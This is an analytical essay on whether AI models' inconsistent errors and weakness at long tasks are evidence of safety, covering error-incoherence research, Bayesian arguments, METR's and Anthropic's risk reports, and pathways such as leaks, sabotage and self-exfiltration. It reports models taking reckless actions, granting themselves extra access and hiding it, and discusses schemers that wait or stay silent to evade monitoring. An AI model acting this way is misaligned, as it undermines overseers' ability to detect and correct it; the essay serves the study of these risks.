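|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Model B | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

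Model B scores as far more "incoherent" than Model A, yet its total error is only a quarter as large. Its score is higher because its squared bias is one fifteenth of Model A's, while its variance is only slightly lower. A rising score can therefore mean either that a model has become more erratic or that it makes fewer consistent mistakes.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of models that anyone can download. These were frontier models in summer 2025, when the research took place, so the results describe systems more than a year behind the current ones. The tests were of several kinds:

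- GPQA and MMLU are sets of multiple-choice questions, the first at graduate level and the second covering many subjects. Each model answered every question 30 times, three times for each of ten sets of example questions in the prompt. For MMLU, the researchers used up to 100 questions per category, or 5,700 in all.
- SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems. Each model attempted the whole set 30 times, with a limit of 250 messages and one hour per problem.
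- A set of safety questions asks models about matters such as self-preservation. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers almost every time. (The researchers picked this example because it was among the most variable.)

Across all these tasks and models, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding. Reasoning length predicted error incoherence much better than model size did.

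### Whether longer reasoning causes the scatter

Harder questions make models reason for longer, so difficulty could explain a link between reasoning length and incoherence. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared attempts at the same question, split at the median reasoning length. On GPQA, the two halves were about equally accurate, but error incoherence was much higher in the longer half. They found the same pattern on SWE-bench when they split attempts by number of actions.

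This answers the simplest form of the objection, but it does not show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. For some questions, short arguments may lead to only one or two of the plausible answers while long ones can lead to any of them, whichever model is answering. A model may also reason for longer on attempts where its reasoning is already confused. Thirty attempts per question were too few to divide the data much more finely and separate these explanations.

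Another of their experiments is evidence against the idea that thinking for longer makes models erratic. Companies let users set a reasoning budget, which controls how long a model thinks before it answers. Larger budgets improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may mostly be a symptom of a model already having trouble. Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets help models go back and correct their errors, though they could not see how the companies had implemented the budgets.

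Later studies also disagree about whether reasoning makes models less consistent. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on a graduate economics exam in five waves, with a red herring added to some versions of the questions. Models with no reasoning mode tended to return the same wrong answer each time, while the answers of models that reason by default varied. This fits the claim that reasoning makes errors more variable, but the red herring lowered the reasoning models' consistency score by only 0.015. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on reworded questions and found that long reasoning made their answers more accurate and more stable, though the answers still changed a good deal.

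### Whether larger models are less consistent

The evidence on model size is weaker, but it matters more to the claim that inconsistency will last. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models' errors were less incoherent than smaller models' on easier questions, but more incoherent on the hardest group. Bias fell with model size by similar proportions in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions, so it made up a growing share of the remaining error. Incoherence on the hardest questions also rose with size in Google's Gemma 3 models, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models.

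The researchers also built a controlled experiment, in which they trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that searches for the lowest point of a function. The function was

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{\top}A(x-b)$$

in four dimensions. One can picture it as a long, narrow valley with its lowest point at *b*. A hand-written program walked downhill from random starting points in steps of fixed size, producing 20,000 routes of 4,096 steps each. The models learned from 90% of these routes to predict the next step from the current position. They had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and so were tiny by the standards of any chatbot. Each model then had to find its own way from 4,096 new starting points, with 2,048 steps for each attempt.

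Larger models followed the right route for longer and got closer to the bottom. Their bias shrank much faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of their remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the correct objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. If the same order held for powerful AI systems, a system able to pursue a goal over a long period would probably have already learned the right goal.

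One objection is that the small models' bias came from lack of ability, not from wanting the wrong thing. A small model that stalled on the way down had no preference for the place where it stopped. The experiment also included only the correct objective, so it could not show how a model behaves once it has learned a different one. Sohl-Dickstein replied that he did not understand the distinction, since lack of ability can cause a tendency to behave in a certain way. That is reasonable as a description of behaviour, but a weak model will stop stalling as it improves, whereas improvement may help a model with a wrong objective pursue it more effectively.

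Sohl-Dickstein also defended using small experiments to predict how much more powerful systems will behave. Measurements of how AI error changes with scale have often held from toy models up to intelligent ones, and he trusts such trends more than thought experiments. Critics had complained that coherence stayed the same or rose with size in most of the paper's experiments. He answered that in two of the three settings, greater intelligence clearly went with greater error incoherence. However, those two were the 2023 survey and the toy optimiser, and results were mixed in the third, which used language models.

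Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, raise a more basic problem with the size result. In the tests on model families, each answer was a single letter, and Hägele and colleagues used a logarithmic score instead of squared distance. With this score, the model's "average" answer is almost entirely whichever option it picks most often. If that option is right, bias is close to zero and nearly all of the error counts as variance. For a single question,

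$$\text{error incoherence} \approx \frac{1-p_m}{1-p_g}$$

where *p<sub>m</sub>* is the share of answers that match the model's most common answer, and *p<sub>g</sub>* is the share that are correct.

Graham and colleagues ran the original paper's code on invented answers. The code gave 1.0, the maximum score, to a model that was right eight times out of nine, and 0.125 to a model that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine.

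Across a whole test, the score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer to the same question, divided by the number that are wrong. It can therefore rise even as a model becomes steadier. Suppose a small model answers ten questions ten times each. It always gives the same wrong answer to five of them, and gets the other five right seven times out of ten. It makes 65 errors, of which 15 differ from its usual answer, so it scores 0.23. A larger model gets the first five questions right every time and the other five right nine times out of ten. Only 5 of its answers differ from its usual ones, but those are its only errors, so it scores 1.0.

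Graham and colleagues then analyzed the original data with four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree and how often a model misses a question that it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in every family, including the families whose error incoherence rose. The result was the same on GPQA. *Same Question, Different Answers* also found that larger Qwen3 models were more stable when researchers reworded the questions.

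This is strong evidence against reading the size result as "larger models are more erratic". It is weaker evidence against the finding about long reasoning. Accuracy fell on the questions where models reasoned longest, and lower accuracy by itself tends to lower the score, yet the score rose. In the comparison within single questions, accuracy hardly differed between the two halves.

Newer models also contradict themselves less than the phrase "hot mess" suggests. In their main experiment, Graham and colleagues asked 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5, 175 short questions 20 times each. They chose clear questions that had either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer, so that a sensible agent would have little reason to change its mind. Another model grouped the answers by position, treating two positions as different only if no single agent could sincerely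 hold both. The models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, all 20 answers took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions. Graham and colleagues caution that their test catches only glaring contradictions, so a good score does not prove that a model is coherent. The test also used short questions rather than long tasks.

### From a ratio to a prediction about behaviour

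The paper's conclusions depend partly on the word "incoherence", which ordinarily suggests confusion and self-defeating behaviour. Hägele and colleagues illustrate their prediction with an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and causes a meltdown. This example describes an agent losing track of its goal during one task, whereas the ratio compares separate attempts.

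After critics made this point, Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post that accompanied the paper and called parts of it "sloppy". The researchers revised the post to make clear that their measure is separate from how many errors a model makes and from how consistent its successful attempts are. The paper's wording also changed, from "incoherence" in the abstract on the Hägele and colleagues conference listing to "error-incoherence" in the current version.

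The researchers also give a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that each state leads to the next according to fixed rules, sometimes with an element of chance. Among all possible dynamical systems, those that optimise one fixed objective have "measure zero", which means roughly that a random draw has zero chance of producing one. But the same is true of systems that play legal chess, and engineers build those without difficulty. Sohl-Dickstein accepted this and said the point was only that developers have to work hard to get any interesting property.

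Developers are working to make AI systems finish long and difficult tasks reliably, which critics say amounts to training them to be coherent optimisers. Sohl-Dickstein replied that companies try to reduce total error and pay no attention to how it divides into bias and variance. He expects models to get better at whatever they are trained to achieve, and his claim is only about what their remaining failures will look like. This is too narrow to support a safety argument, because a model whose failures are rare and scattered is still a very effective agent the rest of the time.

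An agent can reliably achieve its goal even if it works differently each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates outcome consistency, which is whether an agent consistently succeeds or consistently fails at the same task, from trajectory consistency, which is whether it takes similar steps. A burglar who succeeds at every house but breaks in differently each time has high outcome consistency and little trajectory consistency. Hägele and colleagues mostly measure outcomes, so their method would distinguish this burglar from an incompetent one. The 2023 survey might not have, because it asked people how orderly an entity's behaviour seemed.

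### What would count as evidence of safety

One critic imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which would have almost the maximum error incoherence, and asked whether this should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein thought it should. He argued that if such a model pursued a goal it had not been trained to pursue, the goal would probably differ between copies and change over time. He also said the framework easily accommodates a deceptive schemer, an AI that hides a goal of its own, because such an AI would consistently produce an unwanted outcome, which counts as bias.

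A hidden goal would show up as bias only if the tests included a situation in which the model acted on that goal. A schemer that answers chemistry questions honestly would show no extra bias on a chemistry test, and its few mistakes might be entirely random. Low bias on ordinary tasks is therefore weak evidence about hidden goals. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined right answer, and that hidden goals remain hard to measure.

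The framework also allows for models that are consistent and dangerous. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into how far the model's behaviour differs from its training objective and how far that objective differs from what its developers intended. As models improve, the first part and the variance may both shrink toward zero, leaving a system that reliably pursues a badly chosen objective. They therefore recommend more work on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its developers score it. If their result holds, it makes one route to a dangerous goal less likely but does not rule out this one.

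To support a safety argument, researchers would have to count harmful outcomes instead of measuring what share of the error is random. If each run of a model had a 1% chance of causing a particular harm, a thousand independent runs would cause it about ten times, even if the failures followed no pattern.

They would also have to test models that really have a harmful goal, and the existing examples are not very good substitutes. Researchers often make a misaligned model by fine-tuning an ordinary one on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. Graham and colleagues found that these models contradict themselves far more than ordinary ones. One of them, asked 20 times who it was, gave five incompatible accounts of itself. The narrow training, rather than the misalignment itself, may be the cause. In models trained to give politically slanted answers about economics, mixing in an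 equal amount of ordinary data returned coherence to normal. The researchers ran only a few such trials, but a model that acquired a bad goal during broad training might be just as consistent as any other.

The inconsistency would also have to persist despite simple attempts to remove it. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. Averaging eight answers from the invented Model B would cut its variance from 0.08 to 0.01 and its error incoherence from 0.80 to 0.33, with no change to the model. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world usually cannot do this, because it cannot undo an action and try again. But an agent can often compare several plans before it acts, and the researchers expect other methods of error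 correction to reduce incoherence too.

Researchers could test directly whether inconsistency is protective by using broad training to give a current model a known harmful goal, then running it many times on long tasks in a safe simulation, with ordinary tools for checking its work. Inconsistency would be protective if the model rarely achieved the harmful goal but succeeded at ordinary tasks of similar length and difficulty. If it succeeded about equally often at both, the inconsistency of its remaining errors would give no extra protection.

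## The objection that failure on long tasks says nothing about goals

When researchers train a harmful goal into a model, they know what the model is after. With an ordinary model nobody knows this, and the objection is that watching it fail at long tasks does not help anyone find out. It goes as follows:

1. Whether a system finishes a task depends on what it is trying to do and on how well it can do it.
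2. Two systems can have opposite aims and the same weakness. Suppose that both lose track of any job after a few hundred steps.
3. Both will try to do the ordinary work they receive, because even a system with a harmful aim gains trust and access by being useful.
4. Both will therefore fail at long tasks about equally often.
5. So someone who sees only the record of failures cannot tell which system produced it.

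Suppose a company asks two AI assistants to move its records to a new database, a job that would take a person about a week. One assistant's goal is to help. The other's goal is to copy itself onto outside computers, and it plans to use the job to get wider access. Partway through, each loses track of which tables it has moved and overwrites half of them. The company has good reason to keep both assistants away from its databases, but it can't tell from these failures which one to trust.

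Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the point exact. Let *G* mean that a system has a dangerous goal and *F* that it fails a long task:

$$P(G\mid F)=\frac{P(F\mid G)\,P(G)}{P(F\mid G)\,P(G)+P(F\mid \text{not }G)\,P(\text{not }G)}$$

Suppose the prior, the probability before any evidence, is 10%, and that both kinds of system fail long tasks 95% of the time. Then

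$$P(G\mid F)=\frac{0.95\times 0.10}{0.95\times 0.10+0.95\times 0.90}=0.10$$

Because systems with and without a dangerous goal both fail 95% of the time, a failure leaves the probability that the system has a dangerous goal at 10%. Neither a hundred more failures nor a success would change it. If systems with a dangerous goal held back on purpose and failed 99% of the time, a failure would raise the probability slightly, to 10.4%.

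The objection applies to the number of failures, but a transcript also records what the model did. If an assistant overwrites tables by accident and then deletes the log of what it did, the deletion reveals something about its aims that the accident alone would not. Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview describes rare incidents in which early versions of the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task and seemed to hide that they had done so. Such incidents are evidence about what a model is willing to do, whether or not it finishes the task.

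### What happens when ability grows

For a model to cause harm in the ways the April report considers, it must attempt something harmful and the attempt must succeed. In symbols,

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{attempt})\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{attempt})$$

If a model has a 10% chance of attempting harm and an attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of harm is 0.1%. If a successor has the same unknown aims but succeeds 40% of the time, the chance of harm rises to 4%. The first model's weakness on long tasks kept its chance of success low, but was no reason to think it was unlikely to make an attempt.

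Anthropic came to a similar view of Mythos Preview, which it called its best-aligned model so far and probably also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients on more dangerous climbs. It said a much more capable model with similar tendencies would probably be riskier still. Jurkovic and colleagues also found limited capabilities reassuring, but only for the models they reviewed.

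Evidence about a model's goals has to come from sources other than its performance on long tasks, such as attempts to create misaligned models on purpose. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce a model with a consistent bad goal. One of its research models sometimes behaved unacceptably, but in different ways in different settings. In another project, researchers needed heavy-handed training to give a model a consistent hidden goal, and then more training to stop it from readily confessing. These results suggest that such goals do not arise easily. However, the experiments mostly used older models, none stronger than Claude Sonnet 4, and by April Anthropic thought that Mythos Preview's greater capability significantly limited how far the results applied.

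### When the absence of attempts is informative

Defenders of the argument from long tasks can reply that a model's weakness on such tasks still matters, because it affects how much people can infer from never having seen the model attempt harm. In its pilot report, Anthropic expected that a saboteur as unreliable as Claude Opus 4 would fail visibly. If that is right, the lack of visible failures is some evidence that the model has not attempted sabotage.

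Take the 10% prior again. Suppose that a system with a dangerous goal would try something, and is so clumsy that it would go uncaught only 10% of the time. A system without the goal makes no attempts, so nobody sees any (this ignores false alarms). Then

$$P(G\mid \text{no attempt seen})=\frac{0.10\times 0.10}{0.10\times 0.10+1\times 0.90}\approx 0.011$$

The probability falls from 10% to about 1%. Failures on long tasks are not direct evidence about goals, but they support the assumption that an attempt would probably have been detected. As systems become more skilled, the same absence of detected attempts becomes weaker evidence against dangerous goals.

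The calculation also assumes that the system makes an attempt. If the chance that it does so during the period is *a*, and the chance that somebody notices an attempt is *d*, then the chance that nobody notices an attempt is 1 − *ad*. The table shows how the result changes.

| A system that has the goal | Chance that nobody sees an attempt | Probability of the goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Always tries, clumsy | 10% | 1.1% |
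| Always tries, moderately skilled | 50% | 5.3% |
| Always tries, skilled | 90% | 9.1% |
| Clumsy, but has only a one-in-five chance of trying | 82% | 8.4% |
| Waits for the whole period | 100% | 10% |

A clumsy system that usually waits is therefore almost as hard to rule out as a skilled one that always acts. Anthropic recognised this problem in February, when it wrote that a misaligned model might do nothing suspicious for many months after release to avoid getting caught, so good behaviour would not be sufficient evidence of alignment. It thought that models at or below the frontier at that time were unlikely to reach this strategy without earlier failures that revealed the danger. In April Anthropic repeated the warning but gave this reassurance only for models up to the level of Claude Opus 4.6, which was weaker than the model it was assessing.

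A language model does not need long-term planning to wait months for a chance to act on a hidden aim. It starts most conversations afresh, and in each one it only has to do its normal work and say nothing about the aim. The difficult parts are recognising a good opportunity and never revealing the aim, and Mythos Preview did poorly on tests of both. Waiting therefore requires some ability, but much less than a long campaign of sabotage does.

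#### Aims that appear only sometimes

Context-dependent misalignment is a different problem, because the model has no dangerous aim to reveal outside certain situations. The April report describes a spectrum, from a single misaligned agent behind most of what the model does to bad behaviour that one unusual prompt occasionally brings out. Anthropic suggests a rough measure of where a model falls on it: the fraction of possible inputs on which researchers would see misaligned reasoning if they could read the model's internal workings perfectly.

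Suppose the aim appears in one interaction in 100,000. Reviewers who look at 10,000 typical interactions have only about a 10% chance of including even one case. Even if they would recognise any case they saw, finding none lowers the probability of the dangerous aim only from 10% to about 9%. A million interactions should include about ten cases, so finding none would be strong evidence against the aim. Monitoring real use can therefore reveal more than a set of tests, provided that the trigger occurs in real use and reviewers can recognise what follows. Anthropic relies more on internal use and monitoring when it considers narrow misalignment, and says that its alignment audits are less informative about it.

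Anthropic has also deliberately trained a model that would be hard to catch in short tests. The model added bugs to code, but only after people had used it across several contexts with the same memory file. An auditor who began every session with a new file would never see the behaviour.

Rare aims are also harder for a model to carry out, because the trigger may not occur when there is a good opportunity to do harm, and one episode cannot easily build on another. The reply that there have been no attempts is therefore weakest against the kind of misalignment that is least able to carry out a long plan. This is somewhat reassuring, but only about harms that need many coordinated steps.

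### METR and "instinctual" misaligned reasoning

The figure of about 1% also depends on the assumption that a system bad at long tasks is also bad at hiding its aims. This assumption was METR's main point of disagreement with Anthropic's pilot report in October 2025.

Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was very unlikely to be concealing a deceptive motive. To do so, the model would have to keep nearly all signs of the motive out of every monitored context and work out how to do this without writing down any of its reasoning. A model that was unreliable on complex tasks seemed unlikely to manage that.

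METR replied that hiding a goal might not be a complex task. The model might naturally leave the goal unmentioned, or it might have learned to do so in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for what it does. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations would not make obvious. It added that a model could learn to recognise a test in the same way, without reasoning about whether it was in one.

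METR gave an example of how this could happen. During training, Opus 4 could sometimes earn reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and Anthropic trained against the exploits it caught. The model might have learned to ignore instructions when cheating earned reward, and to hide the cheating very carefully. Anthropic had offered evidence against this, but METR did not find it convincing.

A model that loses reward for writing about a bad aim in its reasoning may learn to stop writing about it. Anthropic first told METR that this kind of pressure on Opus 4's reasoning had been negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. According to Anthropic's April report, a technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to written reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning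 episodes for Mythos Preview, a later model. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know whether it had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

We can learn little about a habit like this from the length of task a model can complete, because a model that never raises the subject does not have to remember an elaborate cover story. Suppose the habit raised the chance that a model with a dangerous goal goes uncaught from 10% to 70%. Finding no attempts would then lower the probability of a dangerous goal only from 10% to about 7%.

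A habit of silence could help a model avoid mentioning its aim, but it probably would not help the model invent a complicated attack. Anthropic argues that a model is probably not doing sophisticated step-by-step thinking about a topic that does not appear legibly in its written reasoning, but accepts that some harmful behaviour, such as subtle sandbagging, may not need much thinking of this kind.

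METR considered extensive hidden reasoning in Opus 4 unlikely and agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, based on experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities. METR was less sure than Anthropic that the model had no dangerous goals, but this only slightly reduced its confidence in the overall conclusion because it thought the model was too weak to do much harm.

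### Goals as patterns in behaviour

The objection assumes that a system can have a goal inside it even if its behaviour never shows it. Some philosophers reject this assumption. Daniel Dennett argued that people attribute goals by taking the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In his view, if these predictions reliably work, the system really has those beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters, and there is no need to look for a separate goal inside it.

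On this view, a system that cannot keep pursuing an outcome has the goal only in a weak sense. Suppose someone says that a model wants to take over a company, but the model forgets the plan after an hour, gives up at the first locked account and starts on something unrelated. The supposed goal then predicts very little of what the model does, and saying that it cannot pursue the goal comes closer to saying that it does not have the goal.

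Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, similarly says that an AI system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. People wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself back in, whatever was going on inside it.

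This is a good reply to anyone who imagines that a model that cannot run a small shop has a complete plan for world domination. But failure on long tasks is a poor test of whether a pattern of goal-directed behavior exists, because a goal predicts what a system tries as well as what it achieves. A beginner at chess may lose every game to a grandmaster, yet "trying to win" still predicts most of the beginner's moves. Similarly, a model might fail at every month-long scheme but reliably choose whatever serves a certain aim when one decision is enough. Dennett's approach would credit that model with a goal that a test of long tasks would miss.

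A weak goal of this kind can also become stronger without any change in what the system aims at. *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) describes goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Its example is a walking robot that can recover from a gentle poke but not from a fall. With better legs, it might get up again and carry on in the same direction. Whether we say the robot always wanted to get there or only began to want this properly when it got better legs, it is now more likely to arrive. So the behaviour-based view affects how we describe a weak model more than what we should expect from a stronger one.

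Many safety researchers do not hold a purely behaviour-based view. Anthropic defines coherent misalignment partly by whether the idea of one consistent misaligned agent describes the model well. But it also requires that misaligned computations help cause most of the model's actions, and it allows that the misalignment might not show in the model's behaviour in many situations. Under this definition, researchers could in principle find a hidden goal by looking inside the model.

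### Whether training on long tasks creates goals

The original objection also assumed that ability and goals are independent, since both kinds of system fail 95% of the time. Soares disputes this, describing an AI's failure at long tasks and its apparent lack of desires as "two sides of the same coin". A long project in the real world keeps running into surprises, and an agent that picks a new target at every obstacle will not finish it. To succeed, the agent has to keep returning to the same target, which is what Soares means by wanting.

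If he is right, failure on long tasks is some evidence about goals. Suppose, for illustration, that systems with persistent goals fail a long task 70% of the time and systems without them fail 95% of the time. If the initial probability that a system has persistent goals is 10%, a failure lowers it to 7.6%, while a success raises it to 40%. Anyone reassured by failures for this reason should therefore become considerably more worried when models start to succeed.

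Persistent goals need not be dangerous, though. Soares's second claim, which he admits he supports with even less argument, is that an AI may end up pursuing a different target from the one its developers trained it to pursue. He compares this with human evolution, which selected for people who passed on their genes but produced people who want good meals and admiring friends, and who invented birth control. He warns that by the time developers notice an AI is pursuing the wrong target, it will be good at getting around obstacles, including people trying to shut it down.

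Barnett and Gillen develop the argument in more detail. They consider projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project or curing cancer, which would take many people several years. Nobody can list the steps for such a project in advance, so the developer has to specify the task by its outcome. Nor can the AI memorise an answer to every obstacle, since there are too many and some will be new. It therefore has to work out new strategies as it goes, by looking for actions that still lead to the outcome. They call this behaviour approximately consequentialist and define it with a measure of shared information:

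$$\mathrm{MI}(a_{0..t};\,g\mid s_{t..t+k})\leq\epsilon$$

Here *a* stands for the agent's early actions, *s* for the later state of the world and *g* for whether the agent achieved the goal. MI, or mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another, and *ε* is a small number. The formula means that once you know how the world turned out, knowing the agent's early actions tells you almost nothing more about whether it succeeded. In contrast, whether an agent kept a rule such as "never lie" depends on what it did and hardly at all on how things turned out. Real agents can have both goals and rules, as a chess player does when seeking checkmate using only legal moves.

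According to Barnett and Gillen, the danger is that training may give a system the wrong outcome to pursue and leave out some of the rules it should follow. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. The objection about failure therefore applies to success too, because two systems that perform equally well in training may have different goals.

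Their argument covers long projects full of new and varied problems. They say an AI can be both useful and safe if it only does simpler work, such as writing relatively simple code. A software task can take a person many hours without needing much invention, so a longer time horizon is weaker evidence of strong goals than success on a new kind of scientific project would be.

An agent can also pursue a goal during a task and not afterwards. Soares's argument gives a reason to expect long-horizon coherence, but to carry a hidden plan from one user to the next, a model would also need consistent goals. Training on long tasks might also produce consistent goals if an intermediate aim, such as getting more resources or avoiding interruption, helped on so many tasks that the model came to pursue it everywhere. This requires more than coherence, and neither Soares's post nor the 2024 report measures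 how often it happens.

A critical review beneath Soares's post lists three ways to avoid the danger. An AI could want to finish a long task but want even more to act with integrity. Developers could design its wants so that turning on its users never seems attractive. Or they could choose not to build systems that pursue long goals on their own, although they face economic pressure to build them. The reviewer points out that investors and safety researchers often look at the same weakness, and that investors are paying people to remove it.

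#### What Anthropic says about its training

In February Anthropic wrote that highly complex training environments might one day directly encourage a model to seek power, and that it avoided the "ultra-long-horizon or real-world-facing tasks" that could plausibly do this. It had no precise definition of a suitably narrow environment, so it asked Claude Opus 4.5 to score each environment from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to encourage power-seeking or attempts to change the wider world. The scoring did not run for a few environments, and none of the others scored above 18.

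In its sections on training, Anthropic's April report says that the company does not train on environments likely to encourage harmful power-seeking. This claim is about incentives rather than task length, and the sections do not repeat the statement about very long tasks. An early version of Mythos Preview scored the environments this time, and the highest score was again 18. Staff checked every environment that scored above 5 and found nothing concerning. Such a check could miss another risk the report names, which is that rewarding long-term planning could in theory teach a model to seek power in general, even if every training task had a harmless goal.

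In February, Anthropic said that models trained under its standard practices were "relatively unlikely" to have dangerous coherent goals. By August, its claim about training was more cautious. It said its training processes were "somewhat unlikely" to have produced unknown pervasive misalignment, and it did not mention task length. The two statements use different terms, so they are not directly comparable, but the February promise about task length should not be taken as a description of how Anthropic trains its newest models.

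Anthropic's observations of Mythos Preview fit the first half of Soares's argument better than the second. When something blocked the model during training, it sometimes gave itself more access than it should have had, which is the kind of persistent problem-solving Soares predicted. But its actions were roughly aimed at the task at hand, and Anthropic saw no sign of an unexpected goal that carried over between tasks. The company thought that if the model ever tried to copy itself to an outside server, it would most likely be making an extreme attempt to get past an obstacle, perhaps during a long and difficult task that somebody had given it.

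## The objection that serious harm does not need a long plan

An agent that takes extreme measures to finish an assigned job can do damage within that one job. Such cases are a reason to doubt premise 1 of the argument from long tasks, that a catastrophe would take a long, reliable and mostly unnoticed chain of dependent steps. Someone can accept that agents do worse on longer tasks and still deny that serious harm requires a long task.

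### Four routes to serious harm

A harmful plan's longest dependent chain matters more here than its total amount of work. This chain is the longest run of steps in which each step relies on those before it.

A single act can cause serious harm. An agent that can already read a company's confidential files might post them on the public internet, or an agent with full rights over a database might delete it. Neither agent has to work to gain access, so the danger depends on what the agent can reach and hardly at all on how long it can follow a plan.

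A short burst of actions in a high-stakes setting needs a little more planning. For example, an agent that helps run a regional power network might make a dozen harmful changes in ten minutes. The changes would have to be coordinated, but a skilled operator might need less than an hour to make them, and the best agents already complete most software tasks of that length.

Harm can also build up from many small acts by many instances of a model, none of which depends on the others. Suppose each act would take a person five minutes. The curve for Claude Opus 4.6 implies about a 95% chance of success on a task that short, so a thousand separate attempts would succeed about 950 times. Together they amount to 83 hours of human work. If those 83 hours were one dependent task, the same curve would give a success rate of about 24%. (The curve describes software tasks, and the second figure is an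 extrapolation.)

Of the four routes, only a sustained covert campaign clearly needs long-horizon coherence, because the model has to keep an operation going for weeks, hide it and recover from setbacks. The self-funding AI system that Clymer and colleagues describe would have to do all of this.

Many small acts by separate instances of a model could add up to serious harm, but instances that never communicate will push in the same direction only if they share an aim or a flaw. In its pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reasons that the more often a model would have to misbehave in separate contexts, the more one would expect to see consistent dangerous goals, and it had found none. The evidence against this route is therefore mainly about goals, and failure on long tasks adds little to it. A shared flaw could do damage without any goal. For example, if every copy of a model slightly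 overstated its test results, the errors would add up.

A single harmful act can also depend on many earlier steps. Deleting a database may take one command, but if the agent first has to break into the system, the break-in is part of the task. So the objection is strongest where people have already given the agent the access it needs.

### How the pilot report rates its pathways

Anthropic conceded part of this objection in the pilot report when it said that its general evidence gave less reassurance about one-off actions. It also rated its pathways to catastrophe by frequency, which is how often the model would have to misbehave, and complexity, which is how difficult the hardest single action would be. Together, these ratings give a rough idea of the length of the chain of actions, though neither measures it directly. The last column below is an interpretation, since Anthropic does not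 sort the pathways by route.

| Pathway | Frequency | Complexity | Closest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking company secrets | Low | Low | Single act |
| Doing safety research badly across the board | High | Low | Many small acts |
| Skewing decisions in a major government | High | Moderate | Many small acts |
| Poisoning a future model's training data | Moderate | Moderate | Many small acts |
| Sabotaging selected safety research | Low | High | Single act or short burst |
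| Hiding security flaws in code | Low | High | Single act or short burst |
| Copying itself to an outside server and running there | Low | High | Short burst, then a campaign |
| Running unmonitored inside the company | Moderate | High | Campaign |
| Sabotage at other AI developers | Varied | Varied | Varied |

Only two of the nine pathways clearly involve a sustained campaign, but the others may still be difficult. To lead Anthropic's research astray with a few actions, Opus 4 would have had to find a very important experiment where nobody was likely to notice interference. An expert might need days to find one. A model's time horizon is therefore some evidence of whether it could do a task like this, even if the sabotage itself is a single edit.

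Leaks are the clearest case for the objection. Anthropic thought that Opus 4 would need little skill or sustained effort to leak information it could already see, and that a handful of leaks could have serious consequences. It rated its monitoring as only weak protection and relied more on evidence of the model's apparent lack of inclination to leak. That evidence included a small test in which Opus 4 found documents that seemed to show severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI company. The model leaked nothing in 11 scenarios, each run ten times. If those 110 runs were independent and typical of real use, a leak rate of up to about 2.7% would still fit the result, and a company runs its models far more than 110 times.

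Anthropic judged a leak the most likely of the nine pathways to cause a significant incident, but also the furthest from catastrophe. It could not confidently rank the pathways by likelihood and severity combined.

Deliberately bad safety research is a different problem, because each act, such as writing a buggy program or drawing a false conclusion, is easy and looks ordinary. But the model would have to do this very often without performing suspiciously worse than on other work. Anthropic expected its monitors to catch a model that wrote about such a plan, but acknowledged that the model might not need to reason in writing if the motive and method were obvious from the context. METR's point about "instinctual" misaligned reasoning applies here too. The main limit on the damage was that people still took part in all critical research, a protection Anthropic expected to weaken as it automated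 more of the work. It estimated that deliberately poor work would be unlikely to more than triple the time needed for a given experiment or safeguard.

### Human hours and clock hours

Time horizons measure how many hours a person would need for a task, and METR finds that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A plan that is "long" by this measure may therefore give people less time to notice it than its length suggests. Much of the speed difference comes from taking fewer actions. An agent can often write a program in one go where a person would revise it repeatedly, and it has to look up less.

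If an agent works *k* times as fast as a person and somebody reviews its work every *R* hours, the longest task that fits between two reviews, in human hours, is

$$t_{\max}=k\times R$$

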